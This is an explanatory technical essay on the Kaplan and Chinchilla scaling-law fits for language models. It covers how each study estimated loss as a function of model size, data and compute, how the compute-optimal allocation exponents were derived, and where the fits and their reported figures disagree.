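# The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling-law fits: how they were made, what went wrong and how far they can be trusted

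## What a scaling-law fit estimates and what it is used for

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates how well a neural network predicts its data to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers obtain such a formula by training many networks of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The two fits that have most influenced practice for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly at OpenAI, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), by a team at DeepMind. The second fit is usually called Chinchilla, after the model the team trained to test it. Both teams used their formulas to work out how large a model to train, and on how much text, for a given amount of computation, but they reached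 different answers.

### Loss, model size, tokens and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the text that Kaplan and colleagues used had about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The model's loss, L, is the average of these losses over a large body of text, in nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). A lower loss is better. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. At a loss of 3 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 5%, and at 2 nats it is about 13.5%.

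Models' losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer cuts the text into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. Loss also doesn't measure usefulness directly, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better results on the language tasks that matter. It is still a standard measure, and Cotra and Denain (2026) used it to judge the pace of progress in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had published the losses, which it called log-perplexity, of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on held-out material from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after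 that.

Model size, N, is the number of trainable parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of them are in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers before the rest of the network processes it. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding parameters out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues count them. The choice hardly matters for a big model. One of the larger networks in Kaplan's study, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, has about 1.47 billion parameters outside the embedding table and 80 million in it. A network with two layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million outside the table and 6.4 million in it, so including the embedding parameters makes N about 17 times as large.

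D stands for training tokens, the number of tokens a model processes during training. If no text repeats, D is also the size of the dataset. In Kaplan's formula for L(N, D), however, D always means the size of the dataset, which a training run may go through several times.

Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in training, that is, additions and multiplications. It follows from N and D by a short argument, which How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter written at Google DeepMind, sets out in full. Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the network design in both studies, consists of multiplying by matrices of parameters. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, costs 2N operations. The backward pass then works out how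 the loss would change with each parameter, which costs another 2N. It also works out how the loss would change with the inputs of each layer, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before, and this costs 2N again. The total is 6N operations per token, and over a whole training run

C ≈ 6ND.

The approximation omits the work of comparing each token with the others in its context. That work equals all the rest only when the context is about eight times the network's width, or around 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. For a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a fraction of the network, the formula should include only the parameters active for that token.

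Hoffmann and colleagues compared a fuller count of training FLOPs with 6ND for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios from 0.99 to 1.10. The estimates differ more for their reference point, Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOPs, their fuller count gives 6.3 × 10^23, and they adopt 5.76 × 10^23 as Gopher's budget. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.9 × 10^23. The paper's description of the two models as having the same compute is therefore accurate only to within roughly a fifth.

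### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying the input by a constant factor always multiplies the output by a constant factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data is plentiful and training runs long enough, loss depends on model size (without embeddings) roughly as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.

This gives a loss of 2.83 nats at 100 million parameters, 2.38 at a billion and 1.99 at ten billion. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.84, and each doubling by 0.95, so the absolute reduction shrinks with every step. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

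A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, as Weng (2026) notes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, and the exponent is the steepness of the line. The base-10 logarithms of the three losses are 0.452, 0.376 and 0.300, which fall by 0.076 for every tenfold increase in N. Power laws are attractive largely because anyone can extend the line through the points from small models and read off a predicted loss for a large one.

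The line cannot stay straight forever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that their trends must level off at some point, though they saw no sign of it in their data. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor in their formula, a constant E called the irreducible loss. Only the part of the loss above E follows power laws, so the curve for the total loss bends gently on logarithmic axes. Over a narrow range of model sizes, this bend is hard to tell from a straight line.

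### How to split a compute budget

A team that plans a large model usually knows its compute budget in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. Since C ≈ 6ND, the budget fixes the product of model size and training tokens. Doubling the model halves the text. These are some of the ways to spend Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs:

| Model size (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter (D/N) |
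|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 960 |
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 60 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 1.2 |
| 1 trillion | 96 billion | 0.1 |

Both ends of the table waste compute, for reasons that Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put simply. A model with too few parameters cannot represent all the patterns in the language, however much text it gets. A very large model performs poorly if its training included too little text. Somewhere between the two the loss has a minimum. The compute-optimal allocation is the pair of N and D at that minimum, and both numbers are functions of C:

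N_opt(C), D_opt(C) = the N and D that minimise L(N, D), subject to 6ND = C.

"Optimal" here means optimal for a single training budget, ignoring what happens after training. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion tokens, outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks because it had several times the compute. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless estimated that 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would have been a better use of PaLM's budget. The smaller model would also have been cheaper to run. That saving is large enough that developers of small and medium-sized models often deliberately train on much more text than is compute-optimal. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest models in a developer's range are still frequently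 close to compute-optimal, and that the allocation matters most for them. At smaller scales, researchers also use scaling laws to compare network designs, datasets and training methods before they commit to a full run.

Developers cannot find the best row of such a table by trying every row at full scale, because five trials would use five times the compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a model of this size only once. The alternative is to train many small models, find the best split at each small budget, and extrapolate. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in one experiment with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs per run, or about 1/96,000 to 1/190 of Gopher's budget.

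An extrapolation can span a much wider gap than that. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is over 300,000 times the largest budget in that DeepMind experiment. Developers can now run larger trials than DeepMind could in 2022, but the procedure still assumes that a pattern among small models continues among large ones. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), which extends such laws to batch size, warns that this assumption is crucial and not guaranteed to hold.

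The two studies disagree about how to divide extra compute between parameters and training tokens. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advise about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues advise about 3.2 times as many of each.

Hoffmann and colleagues report the earlier advice as 5.5 and 1.8. Kaplan and colleagues rounded to 5 and 2, and their exponent of 0.73 gives 5.4 and 1.9. The difference compounds, so over a thousandfold increase in compute, 5.5 and 1.8 become roughly 166 and 6, while 3.2 becomes 32. If two teams started from the same model and followed the different recommendations, one would end up with a model about five times larger than the other's, trained on about a fifth as much text.

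### Errors in the loss, the exponent and the ratio

A fit can be wrong about the loss a model will reach, how fast the best model size grows with compute, or how many tokens per parameter are best at a particular budget. It can get one of these right and another badly wrong, though they are easy to confuse.

Both studies describe the best model size as a power law in compute:

N_opt = k × C^a.

The allocation exponent a is the slope of the line on logarithmic axes, and the multiplier k sets its height. Because 6ND = C, the best number of tokens grows as C^b with b = 1 − a, and dividing one by the other gives the best ratio:

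D_opt / N_opt = C^(1 − 2a) / (6k²).

An error in the predicted loss need not affect the allocation. If a formula overstates every loss by 0.1 nats, it still predicts the same best model size at each budget. A formula can also match the measured losses closely and predict the wrong best size, because the loss changes so little near the minimum. By Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a model anywhere between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size can reach the same loss with no more than 20% extra compute. Choosing slightly the wrong size therefore wastes little compute, but for the same reason the losses from trial runs give only a rough estimate of the best size.

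For this reason, Lovelace and colleagues judge a law by training the model it recommends, as well as by how closely it fits the data. In one comparison, they allowed 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes through the data. Their own formula, which adds a penalty for repetition, recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model's loss was 0.14 nats lower. This case lies outside the conditions for which Hoffmann and colleagues made their fit, but the same test can be used for any scaling law.

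The exponent a determines how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with the compute budget. If a is exactly 0.5, model size and tokens grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays constant. With Kaplan's exponent, the ratio falls to about a third of its value with each tenfold increase in compute. An error in the exponent has a larger effect the further the fit is extrapolated. Suppose a fit is exactly right at 3 × 10^21 FLOPs but its exponent is off by 0.04. Its best model size is then off by a factor of 1.23 at Gopher's budget and 1.66 at 10^27 FLOPs. The token count is off by the same factor in the opposite direction, so the ratio is off by the square of that factor, about 1.5 at Gopher's budget and 2.8 at 10^27 FLOPs.

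An error in k shifts the whole line up or down without tilting it, so the exponent is still right but the ratio of tokens to parameters is wrong by the same proportion at every budget. If k is 20% too high, the recommended ratio is about 30% too low. Czech and colleagues show that one of Chinchilla's fitting methods can produce this kind of error even from artificial data with no noise.

Two studies can therefore find the same exponent and still recommend quite different models, and a small difference in exponents can accompany a large difference in tokens per parameter. For example, two of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods give exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, which the paper presents as comparable. At Gopher's budget, however, the first method recommends 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 22 tokens per parameter. The second recommends 40 billion parameters, for which the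 budget allows 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter matches only the larger model, and it can hold at every budget only if the exponent is exactly one half.

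## How Kaplan et al. fitted the loss and derived their allocation

Kaplan and colleagues fitted two formulas for the loss of a language model. The first uses model size and dataset size, and the second uses model size and the number of training steps. The first is much better known, but their advice to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model comes from the second, and from reading the best model size directly off the training curves.

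### The training runs

The models were transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding table. The team counted these as

N = 12 × layers × width².

A model with a count of 768 has a single layer of width 8, and its embedding table would add another 400,000 parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of the count because models of different depths then fell on nearly the same line. When they included it, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on N. The shape of the network otherwise made little difference. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

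The training text was WebText2, a collection of web pages shared on Reddit that had received at least three karma points. It contains 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, and the team kept 660 million of those tokens for testing.

A training step is one update of the parameters, and a batch is the text processed in that step. Most runs had 250,000 steps and a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 2^19 = 524,288 tokens. A full run therefore processed 131 billion tokens and went through WebText2 about six times. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose during the first 3,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to zero at step 250,000. The team read a model's loss partway through this long run to find out what it could achieve with less compute, instead of training it again on a shorter schedule.

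### Laws with a single variable

The simplest fits describe the loss when only one factor limits it. Compute is measured here in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs each).

| Limiting factor | Fitted law | Runs behind the law |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Models trained to near convergence on all of WebText2 |
| Dataset size | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | A model of about 700 million parameters, trained on subsets of WebText2 until its test loss stopped falling |
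| Compute, fixed batch | L = (1.6 × 10^7 / C)^0.057 | The lowest loss of any model at each level of compute |
| Compute, corrected for batch size | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050 | The same curves after a correction for wasteful batches |

The corrected compute law extrapolated well. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which have up to 175 billion parameters, followed L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, according to a review of such fits in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). At 1,000 petaflop-days this gives a loss of 1.85 nats, and the law of Kaplan and colleagues gives 1.88, although the two teams' data and context lengths differed slightly. But the same review found exponents near 0.05 in nearly all fits of this kind, including one to points digitised from the Chinchilla paper. Studies can evidently agree on how the loss falls with compute and still disagree about the allocation,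 so the law's success is not evidence for Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size.

### Loss from model size and dataset size

To describe what happens when both the model and the dataset are limited, Kaplan and colleagues proposed

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D.

They fitted its four constants to runs that combined different model sizes with different subsets of WebText2:

| α_N | α_D | N_c | D_c |
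|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 0.103 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 |

Combining many model sizes with many data subsets was a sound design. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters and the exponents are close, a fit can hardly separate N_c from D_c.

The team chose this form on three principles. First, a different tokenizer should multiply every loss by roughly the same factor. The formula can absorb that factor by changing N_c and D_c, so these two constants have no meaning of their own. Second, the formula should reduce to the law for model size when data is unlimited, and to the law for dataset size when the model is unlimited. If D is infinite, for example, D_c/D vanishes, leaving (N_c/N)^α_N.

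The last principle is that for a large dataset, the extra loss from limited data should shrink in proportion to 1/D. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that overfitting, where a model learns accidental features of its training text, comes from the statistical noise in a finite sample, and that the variance of this noise falls as 1/D. This is why D appears in the bracket with a power of one, while N has the power α_N/α_D. Kaplan and colleagues called this principle more speculative than the others and said that the good fit was the main justification for the formula.

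For example, for a model with a billion parameters and a dataset of 22 billion tokens, the model-size term in the bracket is about 3,520 and the data term is about 820. Raising their sum to the power 0.103 gives a loss of 2.37 nats. With unlimited data the loss would be 2.32 nats, so the limited dataset raises it by 0.05 nats. The same dataset would raise the loss of a model with ten billion parameters by 0.17 nats.

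In these runs the model may read its D tokens many times. The team applied 10% dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's units at each step to reduce overfitting, and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell. The formula L(N, D) therefore gives the lowest loss a model can reach with D tokens when compute is not limited, not the loss after one pass through them. The compute used to reach that loss is not 6ND, which covers only a single pass.

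The fit was poor for the smallest subset, which had about 20 million tokens and took only 40 training steps to pass through once. The joint formula's constants also differ from those of the separate laws more than the exponents do. For a model of unlimited size, the joint formula and the separate law for dataset size nearly agree at 22 million tokens, giving about 4.1 and 4.0 nats. At 22 billion tokens, the joint formula gives 2.00 nats and the separate law 2.10.

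Kaplan and colleagues used L(N, D) to work out how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. The penalty depends on the ratio of the two terms in the bracket, so it stays constant if D grows as N^(0.076/0.103), or N^0.74. To keep the loss within about 2% of its value for unlimited data, roughly the variation they saw between runs with different random seeds, they recommended

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74.

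This comes to about 23 billion tokens for a billion parameters. The team added that training on this much data is not typically the most efficient use of compute, but later authors have confused this overfitting rule with the compute-optimal allocation. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, quote D ∝ N^0.74 as the Kaplan result for allocating compute. In the actual allocation, tokens grow as C^0.27 and parameters as C^0.73, so D ∝ N^0.37. For a model ten times larger, the overfitting rule calls for 5.5 times as much text and the compute-optimal rule for only 2.3 times as much.

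### Loss from model size and training steps

The formula behind the allocation treats the supply of text as unlimited and asks how the loss falls during training:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S_min)^α_S.

| α_N | α_S | N_c | S_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077 | 0.76 | 6.5 × 10^13 | 2,100 |

The model-size term is the loss the model would reach after endless training, and the other term is how much more steps could still lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula to all the steps of their training curves after the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. They described the fits as imperfect but compelling for such a simple equation. The fits are worst early in training, when the curves do not yet follow a power law.

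S_min is an estimate of how many steps a model would have needed to reach the same loss with a very large batch, not the number it actually took. The correction comes from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), a study by some of the same researchers. Each step follows an estimate of the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A larger batch makes that estimate less noisy, so the model needs fewer steps. Eventually the estimate is good enough that adding more text per step brings little benefit, and the extra compute is mostly wasted.

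Suppose a model needs S steps and E tokens to reach a certain loss. The earlier study found that, over a wide range of tasks,

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1,

where S_min is the fewest steps that could suffice, with huge batches, and E_min is the fewest tokens, with tiny ones. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min / S_min. A run with this batch takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens, which is a reasonable compromise between time and compute. Because E is the batch size B times S, the equation can be rearranged to give the two corrections that the team applied:

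S_min = S / (1 + B_crit / B) and C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit).

C_min is the compute the run would have needed with a batch far below the critical size. Kaplan and colleagues measured B_crit for two model sizes, found that it depended on the loss and not directly on the size of the model, and fitted

B_crit = 2 × 10^8 tokens / L^(1/α_B), with α_B = 0.21.

The critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%, rising from about 94,000 tokens at a loss of 5 nats to 1.1 million at 3 nats. The fixed batch of 524,288 tokens was therefore far too large for the weakest models. The correction divides a model's compute by 6.6 at a loss of 5 nats, but by only 1.5 at 3 nats.

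Without this correction, the measurements give N ∝ C^0.88, as Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. The correction lowers the exponent to 0.73 because it moves small models much further down the compute axis than large ones, so the same range of model sizes covers a wider range of compute.

Later measurements cast doubt on the idea that the loss alone determines the critical batch. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that it grew as N^0.47 when training tokens grew in proportion to model size N. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which uses this result to set its own batches, the increase depends primarily on the number of training tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch is clearly not a power law in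 the loss, although it roughly follows one among runs with the same number of tokens per parameter. The Kaplan allocation changes that ratio as compute grows, so it falls outside the case where the power law approximately holds.

Porian and colleagues also question the assumption, used in C_min, that any batch well below the critical size uses compute equally well. In their experiments, performance got worse when the batch was smaller than the best size. They suspected that better tuning of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, might remove this effect.

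### Deriving the allocation

Appendix B of the paper finds the model size that minimises L(N, S) for a fixed amount of compute. The number of tokens is the batch size times the number of steps, so the budget is

C_min = 6 × N × B_crit × S_min.

Suppose the model becomes 1% larger while the budget stays the same. The model-size term then falls by α_N × 1% of its value. Every step now costs 1% more, so the run has 1% fewer steps, and the other term rises by α_S × 1% of its value. The critical batch depends on the loss, but at the minimum a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so the batch stays the same too. At the best model size the gain and the cost cancel:

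α_N × (N_c / N)^α_N = α_S × (S_c / S_min)^α_S.

The training-steps term must therefore be 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the model-size term, so a compute-efficient run should stop when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers typically trained until the loss was within 2% of that level. By their equations, a team that stopped at 10% could reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, about an eighth of the steps and 65% less compute.

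Since the two terms keep the same ratio at every budget, each is a fixed share of the total loss. This fixes how N and S_min must grow as the loss falls, and the batch-size law does the same for B_crit:

- N ∝ L^(−1/α_N) = L^−13.2
- B_crit ∝ L^(−1/α_B) = L^−4.8
- S_min ∝ L^(−1/α_S) = L^−1.3

These figures use the exponents in the paper's summary table, 0.076, 0.21 and 0.76. Compute is proportional to the product of N, B_crit and S_min, so C_min ∝ L^−19.2. A 10% reduction in the loss takes 4 times the parameters, 1.65 times the batch and 1.15 times the steps, for a total of 7.6 times the compute. The share of the growth that goes to model size is the allocation exponent:

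a = (1/α_N) / (1/α_N + 1/α_B + 1/α_S) = 13.2 / 19.2 = 0.68.

The rest, 0.32, goes to training tokens, mostly in the form of larger batches.

This answer depends heavily on the batch-size law. If the critical batch were the same at every loss, the 4.8 would disappear and the exponent would be 0.91, close to the 0.88 the team measured before the correction. If B_crit grew as D^0.47, as the later work suggests, and nothing else changed, the exponent would be 0.84. That isn't a proper re-estimate, because a different batch correction would also change the fitted α_S. Still, the apparent agreement between theory and measurement depends on a relation that later experiments do not support.

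### Three values for one exponent

Kaplan and colleagues report 0.71 in their main text, rather than the 0.68 above. They derive it from the same formula and say that 0.71 matches the direct measurement of 0.73 to within a few percent.

The difference between 0.68 and 0.71 comes from the exponent with which the loss should fall as compute grows, 1/(1/α_N + 1/α_B + 1/α_S). The main text gives this exponent as 0.054, and dividing it by 0.076 gives the main text's 0.71. Appendix B gives 0.052, which matches the value calculated from the tabulated exponents. Rounding cannot explain the larger value, since even the most favourable unrounded exponents give only 0.053 and an allocation exponent of at most 0.69.

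The 0.73 that became famous is a measurement. The team took the batch-corrected training curves, found which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fitted a line through the sizes of those models:

N_opt = 1.3 × 10^9 × C_min^0.73.

This leaves an exponent of 0.27 for training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues assigned 0.24 of it to batch size and 0.03 to the number of steps, and noted that the exponent for steps might be zero.

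Choosing 0.68 or 0.73 as the exponent changes the advice only modestly. Ten times the compute calls for 4.8 times the parameters with the lower exponent and 5.4 times with the higher one. The power law's multiplier differs more. With the constants for L(N, S), the equations of Appendix B give a best model of about 0.6 billion parameters for one petaflop-day, while the measured line gives 1.3 billion. The predicted losses at that budget are still close, at 2.69 nats from the formula and 2.66 from the measured compute law, which shows that the loss is a poor guide to the best model size.

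The model size given by the measured rule also depends on what is counted as compute. C_min assumes very small batches, and training at the critical batch size takes twice as much compute. Gopher's budget was about 6,700 petaflop-days. If all of it counts as C_min, the rule gives 800 billion parameters. If the model is trained at the critical batch size, only half the budget counts as C_min, and the rule gives about 490 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Both models are much larger than Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

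### Why the better-known formula gives a different answer

A reader who knows only L(N, D) might try to derive the allocation by replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the minimum. The outer power α_D does not affect where the minimum lies, so it is enough to minimise

(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + 6 × D_c × N / C.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

N ∝ C^(α_D / (α_N + α_D)) = C^(0.103/0.179) = C^0.575.

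The exponents of the separate laws, 0.076 and 0.095, give 0.56. Both results are closer to Chinchilla's 0.50 than to 0.73. At Gopher's compute budget, the fitted constants would give about 240 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, close to what DeepMind chose.

L(N, D) describes models that could be trained repeatedly on the same text until they stopped improving, so substituting D = C/(6N) assigns them far less compute than they used. The result therefore doesn't show that Kaplan and colleagues had the right allocation in their data and overlooked it. The calculation is useful mainly for checking explanations of the 0.73. For example, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes a seeming paradox: the loss falls faster with data (exponent 0.095) than with parameters (0.076), yet the advice is to favour parameters. The survey explains this by saying that extra data requires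 more compute under C ≈ 6ND. But extra parameters require just as much compute by that formula, so it gives no reason to favour either.

If the parameter term falls more slowly than the data term, the model has to grow faster than the dataset to keep the two terms in balance. This explains an exponent somewhat above one half, such as 0.56. Getting from 0.56 to 0.73 requires the training curves and the batch correction.

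### How much is known about the fits

Kaplan et al. do not name their fitting objective, the measure of mismatch between formula and data that a fit minimises. They also give no confidence intervals for the constants of L(N, D) or L(N, S), or for the exponent 0.73. They judged qualitatively that power laws described the single-variable trends much better than alternatives such as logarithms. They left out one-layer networks because the change from one layer to two causes a visible bump in the data. For L(N), they also left out the largest models, which had not fully converged. Including these models changed the fitted values only marginally.

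Li and colleagues likewise list the paper's fitting method, objective and starting values as unspecified. Such omissions were common, and 23 of the papers they surveyed do not describe how the fits were optimised. When Li and colleagues refitted three more recent sets of training runs using Chinchilla's formula and four different objectives, the recommended model sizes varied widely, though many other choices made a larger difference.

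Kaplan's team gave no intervals for their exponents, but a reproduction gives some indication of the random error. Porian and colleagues trained 16 model sizes with the same batch size and nearly the same learning-rate schedule, and counted parameters as Kaplan's team had. They obtained exponents of 0.86 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.90) and 0.84 (0.82 to 0.85) on two datasets, compared with the original uncorrected value of 0.88. When they tuned the batch size and other settings for each model, as a stand-in for the batch correction, the exponent was 0.72 (0.71 to 0.72). The published measurements are therefore roughly what the method produces, and random error is not the main reason 0.73 was too high. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the excess to leaving out embedding parameters in a study of small models.

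Some of the same OpenAI researchers soon found similar exponents, from 0.64 to 0.75, for images, video and mathematics problems (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*). They concluded that the result for language was general. However, Porian and colleagues note that this work counted compute in the same way as Kaplan et al. and also had a long warmup, so it could have the same bias.

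### A contradiction near a trillion parameters

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all remain true at larger scales. To avoid overfitting, the dataset must grow as N^0.74, which is C_min^0.54 along the compute-efficient path. But the number of tokens used in compute-efficient training grows only as C_min^0.27, so such runs must eventually overfit, even if no text is repeated.

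The predicted losses conflict in the same way. The law for dataset size gives the lowest loss any model can reach with D tokens, and along the compute-efficient path this minimum falls only as C_min^−0.03. The compute law predicts that the loss falls faster, as C_min^−0.05, so the two curves eventually cross. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts losses below the minimum.

The team placed the crossing at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats, and warned that the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Recalculating from the tabulated constants gives 1.6 × 10^4 petaflop-days, 1.5 × 10^12 parameters, 3 × 10^11 tokens and 1.6 nats. The paper gives two figures for the tokens for one petaflop-day, 4 × 10^10 in the main text and 2 × 10^10 in the appendix. Its own definition, 2C_min/(6N), gives 2.2 × 10^10. Using the main text's figure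 would move the crossing to about 10^5 petaflop-days.

This point was closer than the paper suggests when it calls it "still many orders of magnitude away". A full 250,000-step run of the largest model in the study would take about 14 petaflop-days, less than a thousandth of the recalculated value. Gopher's budget was two-thirds of 10^4 petaflop-days, and Llama 3 405B's was 44 times 10^4 petaflop-days. Developers now routinely train models beyond this point, where the paper's reasoning implies that at least one of its laws has to fail.

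Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models of small images and suggested a different explanation. A model that reads its data once does not learn everything it could from it, but larger models come closer. The compute law may look steep only because this inefficiency is shrinking. Once the inefficiency is gone, the loss can fall no faster than the law for dataset size allows. They added that the best balance between model size and data might then change. They also showed that shifting the allocation exponent by 5% moves the projected crossing a long way.

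### Learning rates in short runs

Kaplan et al. listed several caveats. They had no theory to explain when the laws can be trusted, and they had little confidence in the batch-size law for losses far outside the range they had measured. They had not adjusted dropout to the size of the model or dataset. Their compute estimate left out the extra compute that long contexts require, and a setting they had not tuned might have affected the trends.

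The last caveat matters for the allocation because the best learning rate depends on how long a run will last. A run that continues to convergence may need a low rate to remain stable, while a short run may be able to use a higher one. Kaplan et al. compared many learning-rate schedules on a 3-million-parameter model and found that the choice hardly mattered as long as the sum of the rates over the run was large enough and the rate fell to nearly zero at the end. They did not try higher rates in runs that stopped before convergence.

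Compute-efficient runs are of this kind. Under the team's rule, a one-petaflop-day run takes about 11,000 steps at the critical batch size, but the learning-rate schedule they used was designed for 250,000. The team therefore read the best model sizes from losses early in long runs, when the learning rate had barely begun to fall from a peak chosen for training to convergence.

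## How the Chinchilla study read the best model size from its training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues designed their runs so that the learning rate had nearly finished falling by the time they read the loss. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, embeddings included, and estimated the best size for a given budget in three ways. The envelope and IsoFLOP methods find it directly from the measured losses, while the parametric fit needs a formula for L(N, D).

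### Matching the schedule to the run

The training text came from MassiveText, a collection of web pages, books, news articles and code totaling about 2.35 trillion tokens. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021, *Scaling Language Models*) had assembled it to train Gopher. None of the scaling runs went through the data more than once, so each batch was new to the model and the team could use the smoothed training loss in place of a test loss.

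The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens, but some runs must have been shorter. At the lowest budget in the IsoFLOP experiment, 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, any model with more than 200 million parameters gets fewer than 5 billion tokens. DeepMind never released the raw results of this experiment, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so later researchers have used points read off a figure in the paper. The smallest token count among those points is 245 million.

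In every run, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The team tested curves 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long as the training run, and performance dropped noticeably when the curve was more than 25% too long. The final learning rate mattered less. Decaying to zero was slightly worse than decaying to a tenth of the peak, though decaying only to a fifth was clearly worse.

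The schedule matters because part of the improvement comes only when the learning rate drops. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) shows this with a schedule that holds the rate constant and then lowers it quickly in a "cooldown" at the end. The loss falls sharply as the cooldown begins and ends up about as low as with a well-tuned cosine schedule. A loss read halfway through a cosine run is therefore higher than the same model could have reached on the same number of tokens with a schedule of the right length.

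Matching the cosine schedule to the length of training takes a lot of compute, because each length needs its own run from the start. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) calls this a significant drawback of cosine schedules. Someone repeating the study today could do one long run at a constant learning rate and branch off a cooldown at each length they wanted to measure.

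### The envelope method

For the envelope method, the team took models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with the longest schedule 16 times the length of the shortest. The analysis then went as follows:

1. Smooth each training curve and interpolate between its points, which gives the run's loss at any level of compute up to its end.
2. Take 1,500 levels of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and find the run with the lowest loss at each.
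3. Record that run's model size and the number of tokens it had processed by then.
4. Fit one power law to the recorded sizes and another to the recorded token counts.

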